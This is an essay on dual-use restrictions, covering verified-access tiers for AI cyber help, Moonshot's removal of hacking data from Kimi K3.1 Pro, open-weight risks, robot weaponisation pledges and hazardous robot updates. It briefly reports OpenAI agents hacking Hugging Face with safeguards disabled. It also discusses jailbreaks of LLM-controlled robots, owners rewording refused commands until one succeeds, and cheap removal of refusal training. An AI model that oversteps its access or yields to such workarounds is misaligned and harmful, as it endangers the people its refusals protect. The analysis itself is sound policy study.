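*Navigating Dual-Use*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, assumes that every policy on cybersecurity requests will block some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones. Its main example is a question about exploiting a heap overflow, a common type of memory flaw, which could come from a researcher or a state-backed hacking group. Irregular advises developers to weigh the two errors against each other explicitly and to use responses other than simply allowing or refusing. A developer can allow a request and monitor the user, allow it after verification, or refuse it and keep monitoring. Verification can range from a phone number to a bank-style identity check.

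Irregular suggests four signals for choosing a response:

- **Harmfulness.** Some requests point to a bad purpose in themselves. Software that applies non-standard encryption to most of a file system, for example, is more likely to be ransomware than a privacy tool.
- **Complexity.** Material that an undergraduate would learn is easy to find elsewhere, so refusing to explain it prevents little harm.
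- **The user's history.** A new account that immediately asks for advanced attack techniques is more worrying than one with a long record of defensive work.
- **Timing.** A flaw that became public yesterday is more dangerous than one that most organisations fixed years ago.

A developer might apply these signals as follows. The examples are illustrative.

| Request | What the signals suggest | Response |
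|---|---|---|
| Explain how a common persistence mechanism works | Basic knowledge, easy to find elsewhere | Allow |
| Explain the mechanism in malicious software discovered this morning | Mostly defenders will ask, but attackers may want to copy it | Allow and monitor |
| Write a working exploit for a flaw fixed years ago | Expert work, usually for an employer who can vouch for the user | Allow after verification |
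| Write a working exploit for a flaw announced yesterday | The user may be honest, but many systems don't have the fix yet | Refuse |
| Install a persistence mechanism on a hospital's computers without the staff noticing | Very few honest users would need this | Refuse and monitor |

Irregular considers complexity an especially useful signal, because relatively few people need expert techniques and most of them work for organisations that can confirm who they are. This is broadly right for professional security testers, but less fair to volunteers who maintain free software used by millions of people, since they may need expert help and have no employer to vouch for them. The user's history is also an imperfect signal, because a patient attacker can spend months asking harmless questions.

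### Tying sensitive knowledge to authorisation

Wybitul proposes to settle grey-area requests with evidence that is harder to fake than the user's own account. The system would work in five steps:

1. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology or cybersecurity, and publishes the verification that each one requires.
2. A user asks a question and the model begins to answer.
3. A classifier checks whether the answer falls into a risk category.
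4. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the required verification.
5. A verified user receives the answer, and the system keeps a record. An unverified user receives a refusal that names the verification needed.

If the classifier's result is uncertain, the model continues and the system logs the exchange in more detail for later review. Everyday questions need no verification, and the model refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone.

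Wybitul suggests starting with just two categories. Standard content would be open to everyone, while high-risk content would require proof that the user belongs to a recognised institution. The high-risk category includes advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and security knowledge beyond basic textbooks. An outside company would check the user's work email and ask an authorised person at the institution to confirm the affiliation. Anyone could probably still ask how a common persistence mechanism works, but the hospital technician would need to be verified before getting help with an advanced, unfamiliar one.

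An ordinary filter could do the classifying in the third step. Wybitul also describes a more ambitious method based on gradient routing, a way of controlling which parts of a model learn from which training examples. Examples from advanced virology would change only a small "expert" module inside the model. A gate would learn to switch the module on whenever a question required that knowledge, and switching it on would trigger the check on the user. Because the model would need the module to give a good answer, the detector should be as capable in the subject as the model is, which is not guaranteed with a separate filter.

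Researchers have used gradient routing to create specialised modules in small models. Wybitul describes the gated design for large models as theoretical and in need of experiments, and leaves the choice of risk categories and verification methods to future work. But filters that sort a model's outputs already exist, so a developer could build the rest of the system before the gates are ready.

The paper's title is an overstatement, because verification shows who a user is but not what the user intends. A hospital technician can also be a criminal. Verification still helps because it reduces the number of people who can ask and gives investigators a name if something goes wrong. The burden falls on honest people outside institutions, such as independent researchers, and Wybitul acknowledges that unequal access and loss of privacy are drawbacks of the design.

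### Verified access in practice

By October 2026 Anthropic was running a scheme like this for cybersecurity, with ordinary filters instead of gates. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", and that security professionals can apply for versions with fewer blocks. Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026) names the three levels of access as Defense, Red Team and Specialized. A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses.

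Verified users accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). A blog post by claudenews (2026), *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, adds that organisations must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The post also objects that the scheme lets one company decide what counts as responsible security research. That concern is fair, but a developer that blocks such research for everyone makes the same decision more crudely.

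OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Fried reports that the company acknowledged this would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. Two days later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it will help where verification alone doesn't, because a small water company may qualify for access but be unable to afford it.

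The results so far are mixed. Project Glasswing was Anthropic's earlier programme for organisations that secure critical software. Its partners had verified 129,000 flaws by October, according to claudenews, who points out that verifying a flaw isn't the same as fixing it. When Anthropic (2026) announced further help for defenders that month, it conceded that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

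The count of flaws also measures only what approved users accomplished. To judge the scheme as a restriction, a developer would need to know how many honest applicants it rejected or discouraged, how long the others waited, and how many approved users went on to misuse the model. If the developer rejects 200 of 1,000 defenders who apply, the scheme may be doing considerable harm even if no attacker gets in.

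### What Moonshot's data removal achieved

Verified access works only when the developer hosts the model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it tried removing training data instead. It also measured the effect, which developers rarely do.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro was made by training an earlier model, Kimi K3, much further. During that training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning stage, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages but kept the general coding tasks.

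Moonshot then tested the released model against a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with protections against attack switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3 and for a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

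| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

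The likely reason is that writing an exploit is mostly programming. The model has to read unfamiliar code, find the mistake, guess how the program will behave, and test until something works. Fixing bugs takes the same skills, so Moonshot couldn't have removed them all without ruining the model for its customers. Removing data probably works better for limiting knowledge that general ability can't easily replace, such as little-known laboratory details about a particular pathogen.

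A developer that filtered the data from the beginning of training might get a larger reduction than Moonshot did. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which already contained a good deal of security knowledge, and removed data only from the later training.

Results depend heavily on the test, so a score of 81% does not mean that the model can break into four out of five programs. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks involving V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks. However, Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's own test.

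### After the weights are public

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face offered the model's weights for download by 4 November. Filters, account monitoring and identity checks run on the developer's computers, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. Refusal training comes with the weights, but further training can undo it. Clifford cites a study that undid it in several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. In the government tests, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

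The developer of an open model therefore has to act before release. It can choose the training data, test the model, and decide whether and when to publish. The test should cover what the model could do if someone modified it to cause harm, as well as what it does as released. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test, which OpenAI ran before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges and tasks related to creating biological threats. It then compared the altered gpt-oss with other models and found that it still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3.

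This is a much better test than asking the unaltered model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. But it relies on the training methods and tools that OpenAI had in 2025, and someone who downloaded the model that year can apply better methods to it years later.

### The case for openness

Open weights let people study a model, adapt it, and use it on private data without sending that data to another company. Maier reports Moonshot's view that open models also help security defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that powerful capabilities should spread gradually.

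In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Because skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, Saxe expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers. Saxe also points out that AI has been able to help with fraudulent messages for several years without transforming attackers' operations.

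About 100 security leaders made a similar argument in June 2026, after US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. They said the ban took a tool away from defenders while GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, took its place (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). A government imposed that restriction, but a developer that blocks security work faces the same objection.

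The argument about numbers is strongest for hosted models. Saxe wants companies to offer advanced cybersecurity functions widely, monitor for abuse and respond quickly, and thinks attackers will avoid monitored services. If so, monitoring works on hosted models, but attackers will prefer open models, which nobody monitors. Defenders may also lose despite outnumbering attackers, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw and many organisations are slow to install fixes.

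The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos had become public in April 2026. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, an open model of similar ability, had been available for over a month without much visible change. In October, a wave of critical software flaws came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits being nervous, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes the software industry now faces. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. However, a month without a disaster is weak evidence, since attackers need time to learn what a new tool can do.

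How much harm an open model adds depends mainly on which other open models already exist. Moonshot defends its release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by pointing out that the model is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. That is the wrong comparison, because closed models have filters and monitoring that an attacker must get past, and a downloaded model has neither. A better defence is that DeepSeek's open model scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same hacking test. If an attacker can already download DeepSeek's model, Kimi K3.1 Pro probably adds little harm.

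This defence doesn't help the developer of the most capable open model, who can't point to anything comparable. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, and warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Restrictions on closed models therefore give defenders a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model with similar abilities. The leading open developer can give defenders more time by waiting a little longer before publishing.

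### Whether safety depends on the setting

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for safety in the model at all. They argue that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so developers and regulators should concentrate on the setting. Dobbe's view is similar.

Some evidence supports them. TechInformed notes that the government institutes tested closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The results therefore apply to models that ordinary customers can't use. OpenAI had also turned off its usual safeguards when its agents hacked Hugging Face. Fried reports that OpenAI later ran tests and concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible that the same model would have behaved very differently under its normal restrictions.

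For a hosted model, though, the developer creates much of the setting by choosing the filters, deciding who gets verified access and keeping the records. An integrator can add further limits, such as letting an agent read a hospital's security logs but not change anything on the hospital's computers. The objection is a good reason for developers to share the work of preventing misuse with integrators, but developers are still responsible for their part.

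When a model's weights are open, users control the conditions in which it runs, and malicious users will choose unsafe ones. The developer can then influence only what the model is able to do. An attacker who switches off every safeguard still gets much less help from a model that solves a third of the exploit tasks than from one that solves four-fifths. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore assess the model under the worst conditions it can reasonably expect, with refusals trained away and no one monitoring its use.

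## Restricting what a robot can be used for

In October 2022 six robotics organisations promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* lists them as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. A customer who has bought a robot can alter it without the maker knowing, as with published model weights, but the maker can still refuse further orders.

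### What the six organisations promised

The promises in Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities* vary in strength. The signatories promised without qualification not to weaponise their robots, or the software they develop for them, and not to support others in doing so. They promised to review what customers intended to do with the robots, but only "when possible". They also agreed to explore technical features that could reduce the risk, but named none. They appointed nobody to check whether they kept these promises.

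The words "when possible" make the duty depend on how a company chooses to sell. A maker that sells a few expensive robots each month can call every customer, but one that sells through online shops never speaks to most of its customers and can say it kept its promise because review was impossible. This is a poor excuse when the maker chose to sell that way. A stricter pledge would have ruled out any sales channel where the maker couldn't review the buyer.

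The letter also has a narrow exemption for states. The signatories wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that nations and their agencies use to defend themselves and uphold their laws, so they weren't criticising armies for having armed drones. But they didn't say that a signatory could arm its own robots for a government, and their main promise makes no exception for government customers. A signatory that helped an army fit a rifle to one of its robots would therefore seem to break the pledge.

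The signatories asked more of other companies than they promised to do themselves. They called on the whole industry to pledge not to "build, authorize, support, or enable the attachment of weaponry" to such robots. Taken literally, that pledge would rule out ordinary payload mounts, which can hold a rifle as easily as a gas sensor. Their own promise not to "support" weaponisation is more realistic, but it leaves open whether selling a robot to someone likely to weaponise it counts as support.

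Robert Playter, the chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that the public needed to know it could trust the technology. So robot makers had a commercial as well as a moral reason for the pledge, at least where armed robots would frighten customers away. The commercial reason is weaker where the army, or a university that works for it, is a valued customer.

Open Robotics has less control over how its products are used than a company that sells machines, because it gives its software away. It develops ROS, a collection of software for building robots, and Gazebo, which simulates them. In Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), Open Robotics conceded that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit the use of this software in weapons. It can withhold its own expertise and labour, and promised to do so. That might slow a small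 weapons maker, but a larger one can hire engineers who already know the software.

### How far each restriction reaches

A robot maker can screen buyers, set terms of sale, disable robots or deny service remotely, build limits into the product, and give each robot a traceable identity. The table shows how much each measure can do to stop someone who wants to mount a gun on the four-legged robot.

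| Measure | Person who buys from the maker | Second-hand buyer | Owner who keeps the robot offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening buyers | Can stop a buyer who is open or careless about the purpose | No effect | No effect after the sale |
| Terms of sale | Maker can sue or withdraw service | May not bind this person at all | Maker may never learn of the breach |
| Remote disabling | Works if the maker learns of the misuse | Works if the robot still connects | Fails, unless the robot needs regular permission to run |
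| Built-in limits | Work until someone removes them | Work until someone removes them | Work until someone removes them |
| Traceable identity | Leads investigators to the buyer | Leads to the first buyer, unless sellers record resales | Works if someone recovers the robot |

Screening means asking who the customer is and what the robot is for, then comparing the answers with public records and sanctions lists. The staff time this takes adds proportionally more to the price of a cheap robot. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, reports that Unitree prices its four-legged robots at less than $3,000, while Spot, the Boston Dynamics equivalent, costs $75,000. If a proper check cost $500, it would add less than 1% to the price of Spot but about 17% to the price of a $3,000 robot. The cheap robot is also the one that an angry individual can afford. A maker could save money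 by checking only large orders, but it would then miss someone who buys a single robot to shoot a person.

Terms of sale are easy to write, but they forbid only what their wording covers. Unitree prohibits unauthorised modification of its robot dogs and requires users to accept responsibility for the consequences of their actions. Users must also promise not to support terrorism, develop weapons of mass destruction, or use the robot for "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". The terms don't mention rifles or rocket launchers, although attaching one would presumably be an unauthorised modification. The military clause has a larger gap, because an army can always argue that its exercises protect national security. Most of the remaining terms set out who bears the loss if something goes wrong, which does little to prevent it.

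A maker can enforce its terms by withholding updates, repairs or online services, or by sending a command that stops the robot. Unitree already warns customers under sanctions that they may be unable to register or use its products' functions. It could give the same warning to customers who arm a robot. To enforce its terms in these ways, though, the maker has to find out which robot is being misused, and the robot has to be online.

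The maker could avoid the second problem by designing the robot to stop walking unless it receives fresh permission every 30 days. This would hinder honest owners too. A robot that inspects a mine might be out of contact for longer than that, and if the maker went bankrupt, all its robots would soon stop working. Anyone who broke into the maker's server could also stop every robot at once, or do something worse. A maker that uses remote control to prevent misuse has to secure that control very well and tell customers that it exists.

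Limits built into the robot work offline. For example, the payload mount could supply power only to attachments that carry a digital key from the maker. That would hinder armed attachments that rely on the robot's power, but an owner could still strap on a rifle, which needs no electricity. A weight limit wouldn't help much either, since a rifle can weigh less than the inspection equipment customers attach. The robot could use its motion sensors to detect recoil and lock its legs after the first shot, but that shot might already have killed someone, and a stumble on a kerb might trigger the lock by mistake. Makers can also remove limits later, as the drone company DJI did with its flight restrictions.

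The digital key would also hinder legitimate uses, since small firms that make gas sensors would need the maker's approval and some customers build their own attachments. This is another instance of the misuse-use tradeoff, and the restriction seems poorly targeted because it inconveniences many honest engineers and stops only attackers who need the socket.

A unique identity code lets investigators trace a recovered robot to its buyer, though it doesn't prevent an attack by itself. China introduced such a system for humanoid robots in May 2026. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes a 29-digit code with 2 digits for the country, 4 for the company, 6 for the model and 17 for the individual machine. Companies may not sell or deploy a humanoid in China without one, and more than 28,000 robots had codes by the time of CGTN's report. The code identifies the machine, not its user,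 so it helps most if sellers record every change of owner. The system also doesn't cover four-legged robots, the kind people have most visibly armed.

### Armed robots and Unitree

In August 2022, two months before Unitree signed the pledge, a Russian news video showed a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher at an arms fair in Moscow. A black suit covered the robot, but it closely resembled Unitree's Go1. In South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, co-founder Chen Li said that all the company's products were for civilians and that it did not support any military-related applications. Unitree said it had not known of this use and could not trace where the robot came from, and it blamed resellers. That may well have been true, but Unitree then promised to review customers' intentions, knowing that resellers could sell its robots to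 buyers it did not know about.

On 9 September 2023, US Marines and the Office of Naval Research fired an M72 anti-tank rocket launcher from a four-legged robot in California. The Marine Corps' own account, Bray's *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center* (2023), calls the machine a "robotic goat" that can carry sensors or weapons. Air Force Times' *Watch Marines fire rocket from creepy robot goat available on Amazon* (2023) identifies it as what "appears to be" a Go1. The Marines' post about the test carried the tag #Unitree, according to The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher*. This is good evidence that Unitree made the robot, but it doesn't show that the company helped with the test or knew about it.

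In May 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots in a joint exercise with Cambodia. Accounts differ on whether a Unitree robot carried a gun. Members of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote that one had a rifle, while Kharon describes the B1 robots as working beside armed drones and soldiers in a simulated urban assault. But a Chinese soldier told the broadcaster that the robot could replace people in reconnaissance and "target strikes", so the army plainly had armed use in mind.

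Later footage is less ambiguous. Kharon reports that a Chinese military propaganda video from April 2025 showed an automatic rifle on a robot with the logo of Unitree's Go2. In July 2025 a college in Chongqing publicised an exercise in which one Unitree robot carried a rifle and another fired a rocket across an athletics field. State media said students, staff and a military training team had prepared the demonstration together, and didn't mention Unitree taking part.

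The Chinese military may get some of these robots through universities. Nearly 30 Chinese institutions bought Unitree products over five years, according to a Chinese news outlet cited by Kharon. Kharon's own search of procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 found at least eight university customers with government or military licences for classified defence work. At least five were on US or Canadian export control lists. The records don't show that the universities passed any robots on to the military, and one large buyer, Tongji University, said it wanted them for research and student training.

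In December 2022, two months after the pledge, North University of China gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of buying a Unitree robot. The phrase may be less damning than it sounds, since the committee's letter cites the procurement notice under the title of a project to develop ordnance science as an academic discipline. The university might have wanted the robot for a student laboratory. Still, anyone reviewing customers' intended applications should have paused the order and asked what the robot was for. If a dealer made the sale and never passed the description on, Unitree needed a better agreement with its dealers.

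Unitree has said that it does not sell to China's military. It didn't answer Kharon's questions about the exercises, its university customers or any agreements with the army. That silence proves little. According to Austin Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, Unitree might be breaking the law if it described how the army uses its robots, because in March 2025 China restricted what people may publish about its military. The restriction also makes the company's denials harder to check.

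US politicians accuse Unitree of much more than careless selling. In a letter of 6 May 2025, members of both parties on the committee wrote that the company had contributed to defence research, joined programmes that combine civilian and military technology, and signed a partnership in 2025 with Jianshe, which they described as part of the military supply chain. They asked three government departments and agencies to investigate. The letter cites public documents for many of these points, but some of its sources are social media posts, and the members describe one suspicion of technology sharing as speculation.

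The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of "Chinese military companies" in June 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). Officials can list a company without a court finding that it did anything wrong. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) explains that the Pentagon generally may not sign contracts directly with listed companies from 30 June 2026. Unitree can still do business elsewhere in the United States. The US military, American police departments and universities had all regularly bought Unitree robots, according to The Wire China. The listing therefore limits American dependence on a Chinese supplier but does not stop anyone from arming a robot.

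On this evidence, nobody has shown that Unitree broke its promise not to weaponise robots itself. Whether it supported others in doing so is less clear, because outsiders don't know what it told its military-linked customers or did for them after the sale. Unitree's record is worst on its promise to review customers. Armed robots kept appearing for nearly three years after it signed, and it could have responded by stopping sales through untraceable resellers or by asking universities to certify that they would not attach weapons. Those steps might have stopped a less powerful buyer, but not the Chinese army, since a state can compel a domestic company to supply a robot.

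Unitree's customers include integrators as well as armies. The committee's letter includes the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower, in a list of American firms reselling Unitree robots. A company that openly sells such a product is easier to identify than a customer who secretly fits a robot with a rifle. If Unitree knowingly supplies that company, this is hard to distinguish from supporting weaponisation.

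### Working for an air force, and working towards armed humanoids

Agility Robotics, another signatory, makes a humanoid robot called Digit. South (2026) reports in *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections* that on 3 December 2026 Agility and Asylon Robotics announced a multimillion-dollar contract to supply Digit to the US Air Force. Digit will help inspect aircraft at a depot in Georgia, alongside aerial drones and other ground robots. Inspecting a C-5 Galaxy, a very large transport aircraft, by hand takes four to six weeks. Asylon thinks robots and software can reduce this to days or hours.

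This is clearly military use, because the customer is an air force and the work returns military aircraft to service faster. But it isn't weaponisation, because nobody will attach a weapon to Digit or use it to attack anyone. The pledge forbids weaponising robots but not serving military customers, so Agility can accept the contract and keep its pledge. Righetti and Boulanin refuse to equate military use with misuse, which also fits this case well.

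Agility could bear some responsibility for helping an air force without breaking its promise about weapons. A critic could argue that a transport aircraft carries troops and ammunition, so a robot that gets it back into the air sooner contributes to whatever the troops do next. Trusilo and Danks include logistics among the foreseeable uses for which a developer bears some responsibility. Someone who objects to the contract should argue that Agility ought to refuse all military work, which would be a much stricter pledge.

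Agility still has a reason to monitor how the robots are used. Asylon operates its inspection equipment at first, but Air Force maintainers will take over, and the companies hope to extend the service to other bases. People Agility has never met could later assign other tasks to a robot first used to photograph rivets. Signatories to the pledge agree to review customers' intended applications when possible, and Agility can do so here because it knows the customer and the integrator. It could require both to ask before giving Digit a new kind of work.

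Foundation Future Industries, an American start-up that was not among the six organisations that signed the 2022 letter, designs its Phantom humanoids for outdoor work, including in combat zones. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that Foundation gave Ukraine two Phantom robots in 2026 to test in non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. The tests showed that the robots needed stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to stand up after a fall. In November, Foundation presented a tougher version that can carry 91 kg.

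Foundation's defence work is currently in logistics, but the company doesn't rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them. Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) reported in July that the company thinks humanoids may become weapons by 2027. Foundation would require a person to make the final decision to use force, whereas the six signatories oppose attaching weapons to the robots in the first place.

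Foundation is at least candid, and it can't claim that it didn't foresee its robots being used in war. Its condition that a human make the final decision is hard to enforce after delivery. An army that has an armed robot and its software may decide under pressure that waiting for a human is too slow. To enforce the condition, Foundation would need technical control over the firing mechanism or a contract that the army respects. The condition also offers no protection against a private buyer who wants to kill somebody, because that buyer is a human making the final decision. For now, the company's finances may limit its plans more than its principles do. It was late paying staff in October 2026, and its early research deals may not lead to large orders.

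### When a language model controls the robot

Some robots take orders in ordinary language. A language model turns an order such as "check the valves in the boiler room" into a series of steps, and other software turns each step into movement. If the model's developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, one might expect the robot to refuse them too.

That works best when the wording of a request reveals the harm. A model can recognise "shoot the man by the gate" as a request to kill. But the owner could instead tell the robot to walk to the gate, turn until the man is in the middle of the picture, and stand still. These are reasonable instructions for a security patrol if the robot carries a camera, but if it carries a rifle that the owner can fire remotely, following them helps the owner commit murder. The language model can't distinguish the two situations without information about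 what the robot is carrying, and a robot designed for payloads its maker knows nothing about may have no way to provide it.

A maker could help the model detect a weapon by pointing a small camera at the mount and training the robot to stop if it sees one. Owners could cover the camera, so the robot would also need to stop when the view was blocked, which would annoy people whose robots work in mud or smoke. An owner can also bypass the language model, and its refusals, by using an ordinary remote control.

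Refusals can also fail when the command does reach the model. The House committee's letter says that people can hack Unitree robots to override safety systems and spy on others, citing a 2024 paper by Robey and colleagues, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*. "Hack" is a slightly misleading word for a jailbreak, because a robot's owner can attempt one, and better protection against outsiders would not prevent it. Language models have changed a great deal since 2024, so the paper is better evidence that refusals can fail on a robot than of how often they fail today.

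Even a model that refuses nearly all harmful commands may eventually obey a persistent owner. Suppose it obeys a harmful command 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent. An owner who rewords the command 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the robot locks after three refusals and only the maker can unlock it, the chance falls to about 14%. Such a lock is easier to justify for commands to injure someone than for vaguer ones, because an honest owner will rarely have three commands refused on that ground.

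Unlike a chatbot, a robot can also create a physical hazard by refusing to continue a task. If it stops halfway, it may drop a heavy load or block a fire exit. The developer therefore has to design a safe way for it to stop, and should have the model assess the whole task before the robot starts to move.

Some robots learn tasks in ways that don't necessarily teach them to refuse anything. Foundation claims, according to InternetUA, that its control system may need only 60 human demonstrations to master an operation. Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) reports that the AI controlling Phantom interprets situations using video, simulation data and other spatial information. Unless the developer adds a separate check, someone who can demonstrate a dangerous task 60 times may be able to teach it to such a robot. The developer could require approval for new skills, but customers would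 then lose much of the benefit of a robot they can train themselves.

A developer needs to test the assembled robot with the payloads that customers might attach, because testing the language model in a chat window would miss most of these problems. It could give the robot the same 50 commands twice, first with a camera on the mount and then with a dummy rifle. The robot should work normally with the camera, so that it remains useful for patrols, and stop with the rifle. The developer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the sensors.

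### The US ban and China's planned standards

On 28 July 2026 the US government barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from its market. The FCC (2026), which authorises electronic devices with radios and similar equipment, added "advanced robotic devices" to its list of products that threaten national security. The ban covers humanoids and four-legged robots. Shops can keep selling models that the agency has already authorised, owners can keep using them, and the ban doesn't apply to purchases by the federal government.

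The US government's stated reasons are dependence on foreign supply chains and the danger that outsiders could spy through robots or take control of them. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes the incidents behind the decision, all of which involve security flaws or remote access. In the largest, someone gained access to as many as 7,000 robots in people's homes. These concerns are serious, but they don't include misuse by a robot's owner, such as attaching a gun to it. China accused the United States of protectionism, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

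The ban's scope confirms that it was not aimed at misuse by owners. It covers robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and have the listed sensors, software and network connection. It doesn't cover a robot with more than 65% American components by value, regardless of what its payload mount can hold. A company that signed the pledge against weapons would still need special approval to sell a new model made abroad, and the component exemption doesn't depend on signing the pledge.

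The ban might even make misuse harder to prevent. K&L Gates notes that the FCC currently lets makers of authorised foreign robots change their software in certain ways, but requires a separate waiver for hardware changes. A foreign maker would therefore need a waiver to redesign the payload mount on an existing model so that a rifle wouldn't fit.

China's latest proposals also mostly address other concerns. On 2 December 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoids. Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe the ethics standard in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Robots would have to protect private data, remind people that they are machines, and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. Users would have to confirm before any intimate physical contact. The report mentions no rule against attaching weapons.

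The proposal most relevant to misuse is a unique, tamper-proof identifier for each robot. According to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026), it would let authorities trace an "ethics incident" to whoever is responsible. Another of the nine standards covers data recording, which could help investigators establish what a robot did and on whose command, depending on what the ministry requires robots to record. Unitree, one of the companies helping to draft the ethics standard, has more experience than most with the difficulty of tracing robots through resellers, but it would also bear some of the cost of a strict rule.

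## Software updates that add hazardous functions

A robot maker can change what its machine does long after selling it, through a software update. A hazardous update adds a dangerous function to a product already sold, or removes a safeguard from it. These updates pose a separate problem because any screening of buyers took place before the product changed. A dealer in 2024 may have asked a customer why he wanted a walking camera platform and accepted his answer. If an update later enables the robot to follow people, the dealer may never have considered whether that customer should own such a machine.

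An update also spreads faster than a new robot model. Customers buy a new model over months or years, so the developer may learn of a problem while few people own one. An update can reach every connected robot within days.

### Four kinds of hazardous update

The most obvious kind of hazardous update adds a new function. For example, a robot that used to walk only where its owner steered it might be updated to follow people. The engineers know they are adding this function, so they have a natural time to ask how people could misuse it.

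Other updates remove a safeguard that blocked or slowed certain uses, without changing the machine's abilities. Developers can easily mistake this for a convenience, because customers complain about safeguards. The people a safeguard protects are often not customers, and they rarely tell the company that they value it.

A developer can also replace the AI model inside a product. Suppose a robot takes spoken orders through a language model, and its developer swaps in a newer one. The release notes may mention only better speech understanding, yet the new model may carry out orders that the old one refused or couldn't manage. Nobody chose to add those abilities, so the developer will find them only by testing the robot again. If the model runs on another company's computers, the robot's behaviour may change even if its maker releases no update.

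Finally, an update can open an interface that lets other people's code control the product. The robot does nothing new on the day of release, and the harm depends on programs that nobody has written yet, so this kind of update is the hardest to test. It is also often the hardest to reverse, because honest customers soon build products that rely on the interface.

### How DJI turned no-fly zones into warnings

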